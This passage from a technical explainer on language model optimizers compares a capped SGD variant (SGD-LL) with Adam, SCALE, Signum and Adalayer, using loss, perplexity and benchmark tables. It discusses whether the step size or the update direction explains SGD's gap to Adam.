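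The table also shows how much extra text SGD-LL needs to match Adam, which is a more practical measure of the gap. SGD-LL reached a loss of 2.89 after 52 billion tokens, while Adam reached it after 20.8 billion. After 20.8 billion tokens, SGD-LL was at 2.95, slightly worse than the 2.94 Adam had reached after 10.4 billion. SGD-LL therefore needs roughly 2 to 2.5 times as many tokens as Adam for the same loss. The estimate is rough because the losses are rounded and Adam's curve is nearly flat by then. Still, a gap of 1% or 2% in loss would be expensive in a large training run.

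### Accuracy on other tasks

Glentis and colleagues also tested the three 7B models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompts. The chance column in the table below shows the approximate accuracy of random guessing, based on the number of answer options.

| Benchmark | Chance | Adam | SGD-LL | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 25% | 30.6% | 28.7% | 20.2% |
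| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 29.4% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 50% | 60.0% | 56.8% | 37.8% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 25% | 51.8% | 48.8% | 27.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 25% | 26.6% | 26.0% | 17.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50% | 76.1% | 76.3% | 61.9% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 25% | 88.6% | 85.1% | 11.6% |
| WinoGrande (resolving references) | 50% | 62.6% | 57.6% | 49.3% |
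| Average | 34% | 57.6% | 55.2% | 31.9% |

SGD-LL's average was 4.2% below Adam's in relative terms, and plain SGD's was 44.6% below. But these averages include the score a model would get by guessing. Adam's average was about 23 points above chance and SGD-LL's about 21, so SGD-LL's gain over guessing was roughly a tenth smaller. The model trained with plain SGD averaged below chance, even after 100 billion tokens, and did clearly better than chance only on PIQA.

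SGD-LL was behind Adam on seven of the eight benchmarks and marginally ahead on PIQA. Its largest deficit was 5 points, on WinoGrande.

### What a stronger correction achieves

A small change to SGD can close more of the gap than SGD-LL does. *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design*, from some of the same researchers, studies the minimum changes plain SGD needs to match the best optimizers. Hong describes the resulting optimizer, SCALE, which scales each column of a weight matrix's gradient to the same length at every step and keeps momentum only in the output layer, where each column belongs to one token class.

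| Perplexity | 130M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam (stronger of two versions) | 22.20 | 16.80 | 13.30 |
| SCALE | 22.57 | 16.32 | 13.49 |

SCALE stayed within 2% of Adam's perplexity or beat it, while SGD-LL's perplexity was 8% to 14% above Adam's at the same sizes. The two comparisons come from separate series of runs, so only each method's gap to its own Adam baseline is comparable. SGD-LL's capping shortens the steps of the most frequent tokens but leaves rare tokens with the same learning rate as everything else. SCALE's column scaling also lengthens the steps of rare tokens, as Adam does. SGD-LL may therefore trail Adam partly because it lacks these differences in effective rate between parameters.

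### How strong was the SGD baseline?

The starting gaps of 49% to 63% depend on how well plain SGD was tuned. Glentis and colleagues tuned its learning rate but kept momentum at 0.9 and didn't clip gradients. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD did best with momentum of 0.98 for batches of 64 and 256 sequences, and 0.95 for batches of 1,024.

Higher momentum should help SGD take larger steps. For the quadratic loss used earlier, with curvature $\lambda$, the learning rate limit is

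$$\eta<\frac{2(1+\beta)}{(1-\beta)\,\lambda}$$

The largest stable learning rate is $38/\lambda$ at $\beta=0.9$, $78/\lambda$ at 0.95 and $198/\lambda$ at 0.98. If the same formula governed the 130M model, raising momentum to 0.98 would lift plain SGD's limit from 0.5 to about 2.6, still far below 100. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) gives a small-scale example of the effect. At a learning rate of 1, with 32 sequences of 256 tokens per batch, SGD without momentum diverged on a language model, while SGD with momentum of 0.9 or 0.95 reached a low loss.

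Clipping the overall gradient norm matters too, since the large-batch SGD runs by Srećković and colleagues diverged without it. With that cap and tuned momentum, they and Zhang, Islamov and colleagues found smaller gaps:

| | Glentis | Srećković | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 130M | 160M | 50M |
| Tokens per batch | 524,288 | 524,288 | 262,144 |
| Steps | 5,000 | 2,500 | 3,800 |
| Training tokens | 2.6 billion | 1.3 billion | 1 billion |
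| SGD momentum | fixed at 0.9 | tuned, best 0.95 | tuned, 0.9 to 0.999 |
| Clipping of the overall gradient norm | none | at 1 | at 1 |
| SGD's loss above Adam's | 63% | 24% | 8.5% |
| SGD's perplexity ÷ Adam's | 7.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The losses behind the 24% are the logarithms of the perplexities that Srećković and colleagues report.

Their experiment is the closest match to the 130M example. The model is slightly larger, the batch contains the same number of tokens, and the run has half as many steps, which should put SGD at a greater disadvantage. Yet the gap between SGD and Adam is much smaller, and the obvious candidates for explaining this are tuned momentum and clipping, though the training text, the tokenizer and details of the model also differ.

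The 8.5% gap is harder to apply to other training setups. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model and half as many tokens per batch, both of which could make training with SGD easier. Their transformer also had extra normalization of the queries, keys and embeddings, and they compared training losses instead of validation losses. They tried learning rates only in powers of ten, up to 1 for SGD, so a finer search might have given a somewhat different gap. They did find the same shift towards Adam with larger batches in a 250M model trained on 5 billion tokens.

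The learning rates may not be comparable either. PyTorch omits the factor $1-\beta$ from its SGD by default. If Srećković and colleagues used that form, the effective rate of their best run at 1,024 sequences was 10, which is 20 times the limit for plain SGD in the 130M example. Zhang and colleagues used a rate of 0.3 with momentum of 0.95 for one long SGD run, which would be an effective rate of 6 in the same form.

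What the smaller gaps mean depends on whether the update included the factor. If it did not, the effective rates were 6 and 10, so the stronger baselines were taking much larger steps, and their better results support the step-size explanation. If it did, SGD came within 8.5% to 24% of Adam at rates close to those of Glentis and colleagues, and large rates matter less than the 130M comparison implies.

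In the first case, the global cap would also have allowed updates about as large as SGD-LL's. A gradient of norm 1 at an effective rate of 10 gives a step of length at most 10, or about 0.0008 per weight in a 160M model, compared with SGD-LL's layer cap of 0.0005. But a global cap limits only the total size of the step, so the gradients for a few frequent tokens can still make up most of it.

SGD-LL's gap of 2% to 4% is measured against Adam, so a weak plain SGD baseline doesn't affect it. The baseline does affect how much of the improvement can be attributed to the large learning rate. If better settings had cut plain SGD's gap in the 130M example to 24%, SGD-LL would have removed about four fifths of it, and if they had cut it to 8.5%, about half. The missing experiment is plain SGD with tuned momentum and global clipping on the 130M model. Tuning momentum might also improve SGD-LL, which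 used 0.9 throughout.

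## Is it the size of the step or its direction?

SGD-LL takes far longer steps than plain SGD, but its caps also change the direction of some steps. Adam's steps also differ from SGD's in both length and direction, so a higher learning rate can reproduce only part of what Adam does.

### Level and spread

Adam multiplies each parameter's momentum by an effective rate $a_{t,i}$. This rate splits into a factor shared by all parameters and a factor that differs between them:

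$$a_{t,i}=\bar a_t\,s_{t,i},\qquad \bar a_t=\frac{\lVert a_t\odot m_t\rVert}{\lVert m_t\rVert}$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The level $\bar a_t$ is the length of Adam's step divided by the length of the momentum, so SGD with a learning rate of $\bar a_t$ would take a step as long as Adam's from the same momentum. The factors $s_{t,i}$ are the spread, and if they differ from one another, Adam's step points in a different direction from SGD's.

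A few large gradients are enough to make SGD and Adam update the weights in very different directions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 weights have momentum entries of 100, the rest have entries of 1, and Adam's per-weight learning rates cancel the difference exactly. The angle between the two updates is then about 79 degrees.

| | 100 weights | 9,900 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum entry | 100 | 1 |
| Adam's effective rate | 0.01 | 1 |
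| Adam's step | 1 | 1 |
| SGD's step at a learning rate of 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |

Both steps have a length of about 100, so the level is 0.1. But 99% of SGD's squared step length falls on 1% of the weights. The cosine similarity of the two steps is only 0.2, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

Here, SGD can match the length of Adam's steps at a learning rate a tenth of the effective rate that most weights get from Adam. In the 130M example, Adam's updates were over 100 times as long as those of SGD at a learning rate of 0.5. If the momentum was about equally long in both runs, SGD would have needed a learning rate above 50 to match Adam's step length, which is the same order of magnitude as SGD-LL's 100.

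### Grafting one optimizer's length onto another's direction

Agarwal, Anil and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates*, introduced an experiment called grafting that separates length from direction. At each step, the training program computes the steps that two optimizers would take from the current weights. It then moves in the direction of one, $\Delta_D$, by the length of the other, $\Delta_M$:

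$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{\lVert\Delta_M\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_D\rVert}\,\Delta_D$$

Grafting can match step lengths across the whole model or separately in each layer, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model has two layers of one weight each, with gradients of 100 and 1, and Adam takes a step of 1 in both. Grafting Adam's length onto SGD's direction across the whole model gives steps of 1.41 and 0.014. Grafting layer by layer gives steps of 1 and 1, the same as Adam's. If SGD did badly on this model, the global graft would suggest that its direction was the problem, while the layer-wise graft would suggest that its step lengths were.

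Agarwal and colleagues used layer-wise grafting in their main experiments, without re-tuning the learning rate for any combination. They trained a 26M-parameter ResNet on ImageNet and a 375M-parameter transformer on English-to-French translation. Besides SGD and Adam, they included AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam that sums all past squared gradients instead of averaging recent ones. Higher scores are better in both columns.

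| Length from | Direction from | Image accuracy | Translation score (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | SGD | 75.4% | 39.8 |
| SGD | Adam | 72.8% | 40.0 |
| Adam | SGD | 74.1% | 40.6 |
| Adam | Adam | 73.0% | 41.2 |
| AdaGrad | SGD | 65.0% | 41.4 |
| AdaGrad | AdaGrad | 65.3% | 41.6 |

With AdaGrad's step lengths, accuracy on images was about 65% whichever optimizer supplied the direction. Those step lengths also gave the best translations. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that an optimizer's implicit step sizes are the most important factor in its training curve. In translation, Adam led SGD by 1.4 points. Adam's step lengths alone recovered 0.8 points of that lead, while its directions alone recovered 0.2, which is within the variation between runs.

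This is weaker support for the step-size explanation than it appears, because SGD was already close to Adam. Each batch held 384 sequences, or about 12,000 tokens at roughly 30 tokens per sentence, and SGD also does well in language modelling at that batch size.

The layer-wise step lengths also contained part of the spread in effective learning rates. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a single multiplier, the same for all layers, could replace them. For images, AdaGrad competed with SGD and Adam once its learning rate was multiplied by $0.2+0.0001t$, which rises from 0.2 to 5.2 over 50,000 steps. For translation, they could not get SGD to train like AdaGrad with a correction of this kind. The corrections that individual layers needed were many orders of magnitude apart in the transformer, whereas in the ResNet they rose and fell together. In the transformer, grafting therefore gave SGD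 a separate learning rate for every layer, which plain SGD cannot have at any setting.

### Grafting at a large batch size

Srećković and colleagues repeated the experiment on their 160M language model with 1,024 sequences per batch, where SGD was far behind Adam. Updates with Adam's direction and SGD's length did about as well as Adam, while updates with SGD's direction and Adam's length did about as badly as SGD. They concluded that SGD's main problem with large batches is the direction of its updates.

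The learning rate was tuned again for each grafted optimizer. Because it multiplies the whole grafted step, tuning can make "SGD's length" a hundred times longer. The graft keeps only SGD's pattern of step lengths over time, with longer steps whenever the momentum is larger. The first result therefore shows that Adam's direction works with that pattern at a suitable scale, but not that Adam would do well with steps as short as plain SGD's.

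The reverse graft, which combined SGD's direction with step lengths that rose and fell as Adam's do, is more informative. It did badly even at the best learning rate in the sweep. Longer steps therefore can't make SGD work well unless its direction also changes. This is consistent with the 130M example, where plain SGD diverged at learning rates above 0.5, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Neither study shows how much of the direction has to change before long steps become usable.

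Srećković and colleagues don't specify whether they matched step lengths globally or layer by layer. If they matched them layer by layer, the graft would already have corrected how step length is divided among layers, and the fault in SGD's direction would have to lie within individual layers. If they matched them globally, the fault could lie in that division. Global matching would also help explain why Agarwal and colleagues got a different result, although the much larger batch could explain it too.

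### Capping the largest entries

Srećković and colleagues also changed SGD's direction without using Adam. At each step, they capped the largest 5%, 10% or 20% of the momentum entries at the size of the smallest entry in that group. Capping 10% worked best, but the three settings gave similar results, and all three narrowed the gap to Adam without closing it.

In the example with 10,000 weights, this cap would give SGD the same direction as Adam, because only one small group of entries is much larger than the rest. Real momentum entries differ by many orders of magnitude, so the uncapped 80% to 95% still vary widely in size. The capped entries came from every layer of the model, with the highest share in the normalization layers.

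Capping more entries moves SGD towards sign descent. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) compares several optimizers along this range on a 160M model. Each batch had 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the same 524,288 tokens as in the 130M example, and training ran for about 6,100 steps. Orvieto and Gower tuned learning rate and momentum for every method that uses them, in 582 runs altogether. The last column converts their perplexities to losses.

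| Optimizer | Perplexity | Loss above Adam's |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 21.86 | |
| Sign descent with momentum (Signum) | 23.23 | 2% |
| Adam without momentum (RMSprop) | 27.04 | 7% |
| SGD, individual momentum entries capped | 33.40 | 14% |
| Sign descent without momentum | 36.78 | 17% |
| SGD, overall gradient norm capped | 37.76 | 18% |
| SGD without clipping | 53.62 | 29% |

Without clipping, SGD's gap is 29%, less than half the 63% in the 130M example. The model, text and sequence length differ, but the smaller gap adds to the evidence that the 130M example's SGD baseline was weak.

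Capping the overall gradient norm limits the length of each gradient without changing its direction. This reduced the gap from 29% to 18%. Capping individual entries, which does change the direction, reduced it to 14%, and Signum reduced it to 2%.

Signum's effective rate for a weight is $\eta/|m_i|$, so its rates vary across weights at least as much as Adam's. But Signum lacks Adam's response to noise. Adam moves a weight by $\eta\,|m_i|/\sqrt{v_i}$. The ratio $|m_i|/\sqrt{v_i}$ is about 1 if the gradient is steady, but momentum at $\beta=0.9$ shrinks it to about 0.23 if the gradient is pure noise. Signum moves the weight equally far in both cases, which may be why it trained more slowly than Adam.

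The gap between the two also depends on the setup. Orvieto and Gower found that it fell from about 1.4 points of perplexity to 0.7 when they shortened the sequences to 512 tokens. Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2025) also used 512-token sequences in *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models* and found that Signum performed about as well as Adam.

Sign descent needs momentum to do well. Without it, sign descent did barely better than SGD with a global cap, even though every weight moved equally far. Equalizing the step sizes helps little if many of the signs come from noise.

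### One rate per layer, one rate per token class

Signum and Adam set a rate for every weight, but SGD may not need a separate one for each. Zhao and colleagues tested Adalayer, a coarser version of Adam that averages the squared gradients over a whole layer and gives all of its weights the same effective rate. Their main model had 150 million parameters outside the embedding, and each batch held 131,072 tokens, a quarter of the batch size in the 130M example.

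Adalayer performed poorly until Zhao and colleagues gave each token class in the output layer its own rate, after which it recovered most of Adam's performance. This version, Adalayer*, uses a single rate within each token's weight vector and within each other layer. Its effective rates varied by several orders of magnitude between token classes but were very similar between the attention and feed-forward matrices. The normalization layers had much lower rates than the matrices.

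That pattern suggests that the matrices could share a single SGD learning rate. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained only the output layer with Adalayer* and everything else with momentum SGD, trying SGD learning rates from 0.1 to 3,160. This did better than SGD alone but was still sensitive to the learning rate. When they also used Adalayer* for the normalization layers, the model matched full Adalayer* over a wide range of SGD learning rates. Using Adalayer* on the matrices and SGD on the output and normalization layers did not match Adam's performance.

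To remove the changes in effective rate over time, Zhao and colleagues passed 1,000 batches through an untrained model to estimate each layer's gradient size, then fixed those estimates for the rest of training, except in the output and normalization layers, which kept adapting. The remaining matrices therefore trained with SGD at learning rates whose ratios never changed. The 150M model almost matched full Adalayer*, and a 300M model came close to Adam's best result.

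These experiments are the best evidence that the spread matters in a small part of the model. The attention and feed-forward matrices hold most of the weights and seem to need little more than a suitable level. Zhang and colleagues also found that the output layer mattered most, but that the normalization layers mattered much less than Zhao and colleagues had found, possibly because Zhang and colleagues tuned momentum and capped the gradient norm, which could already have protected sensitive normalization weights from large steps.

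### Normalizing columns

The SCALE optimizer has an intermediate spread of effective learning rates. Its column scaling gives all the weights in a column the same rate, $\eta/\lVert g_{\text{col}}\rVert$, or roughly one rate per thousand weights in a 130M LLaMA model.

*Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* tested four kinds of normalization without momentum before settling on column-wise normalization. The table gives perplexities for LLaMA models trained on C4.

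| | 60M | 130M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix, as in Muon | 34.15 | 25.25 | 18.73 |
| Columns | 39.89 | 28.85 | 20.38 |
| Rows | 79.27 | 37.67 | 21.63 |
| Individual entries (sign descent) | 54.36 | 40.42 | 27.95 |
| Columns, with momentum in the output layer (SCALE) | 30.81 | 22.57 | 16.32 |
| Adam (stronger of two versions) | 28.77 | 22.20 | 16.80 |

All four rules make the length of a layer's step independent of the size of the gradient, so a gradient spike can't lengthen it. Much of the difference between the rules must therefore come from the direction of the step, although they also divide the total step differently among layers.

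Dividing each row of the output layer's gradient by its length leaves the imbalance between frequent and rare tokens in place, because a row contains one entry for each of the 32,000 token classes. With row normalization, some entries in the 130M model's output layer were as large as 150, and training became unstable. Dividing each column by its length removes the imbalance. The advantage of columns over rows shrank as the models grew, from a factor of two in perplexity at 60M to 6% at 350M. Over the same range, the share of the weights in the first and last layers fell from over half to about a fifth.

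Adding momentum to the output layer alone reduced perplexity from 28.85 to 22.57 in the 130M model. The researchers chose that layer because its gradients had the highest variance, which they estimated by comparing ordinary batches with much larger ones. SCALE also uses Adam for normalization weights, so it isn't a pure test of column normalization. Still, it nearly matches Adam even though all the weights in a column share the same effective rate.

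### Is SGD-LL still SGD?

Glentis and colleagues argue that SGD-LL remains close to plain SGD because it usually clips fewer than 100 token classes and no layers. They also compared the whole update before and after clipping at every step of the 130M run, and the cosine similarity was close to 1 after an unstable early phase.

On this reading, the caps are a safeguard, and the improvement comes from the size of the step. Nearly all weights receive an ordinary SGD step with a learning rate of 100. The losses support this reading, since either cap alone barely helped at a learning rate of 0.5.

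The opposite reading starts from which classes the caps affect. They are the classes with the largest momentum, mostly frequent tokens. Under Zipf's law, the 100 most common tokens are only 0.3% of the vocabulary but about 47% of the text. Ignoring the cap on layers, SGD-LL's effective rate for token class $i$ is

$$a_i=\eta_t\,\min\Big\{1,\frac{\delta}{\lVert m_i\rVert}\Big\}$$

At the peak learning rate of 100, a class whose momentum is ten times the threshold $\delta$ gets a rate of 10, while uncapped classes get 100. Above the threshold, the rate is inversely proportional to the momentum, much as Adam's rate falls with the size of the gradient. SGD-LL's learning rates therefore vary to a limited extent, mostly in the output layer, where Zhao and colleagues found that separate rates matter most.

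A cosine similarity near 1 doesn't decide between these readings, because a small part of an update can determine whether training is stable. Suppose that 1% of the squared length of an update lies in a direction with a curvature of 76, the rough estimate for the largest curvature in the 130M model. The rest lies in directions with a curvature of 0.38, the most that a learning rate of 100 can tolerate. The curvature along the whole update is then

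$$0.01\times76+0.99\times0.38\approx1.14$$

Removing the 1% lowers this to 0.38, a reduction of two thirds, but the old and new updates have a cosine similarity of 0.995. If the 1% were left in place, it would grow at every step until training diverged. The comparison also leaves out the early phase, when clipping changes the direction more and most divergence is likely to begin.

Neither the size of the step nor its direction explains the gap alone. SGD-LL is plain SGD for most weights at most steps, and its results show that a single large learning rate suits those weights. But SGD-LL must also treat a few token classes differently, because plain SGD with one rate for everything diverges at rates far below 100. This is consistent with the failure of SGD's direction in the grafting experiment. If a few components make long steps unstable, lengthening the whole step fails, even though correcting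 those components would barely change its direction.

SGD-LL still can't raise the effective rates of rare tokens, which may be part of why it trails Adam by more than SCALE does. Signum also raises the rates of weights with small gradients and fits the same pattern. Its perplexity at 160M was 6% above Adam's, compared with 14% for SGD-LL at 130M. These figures come from separate studies with different Adam baselines, so they show only roughly how much the missing spread in effective rates matters.
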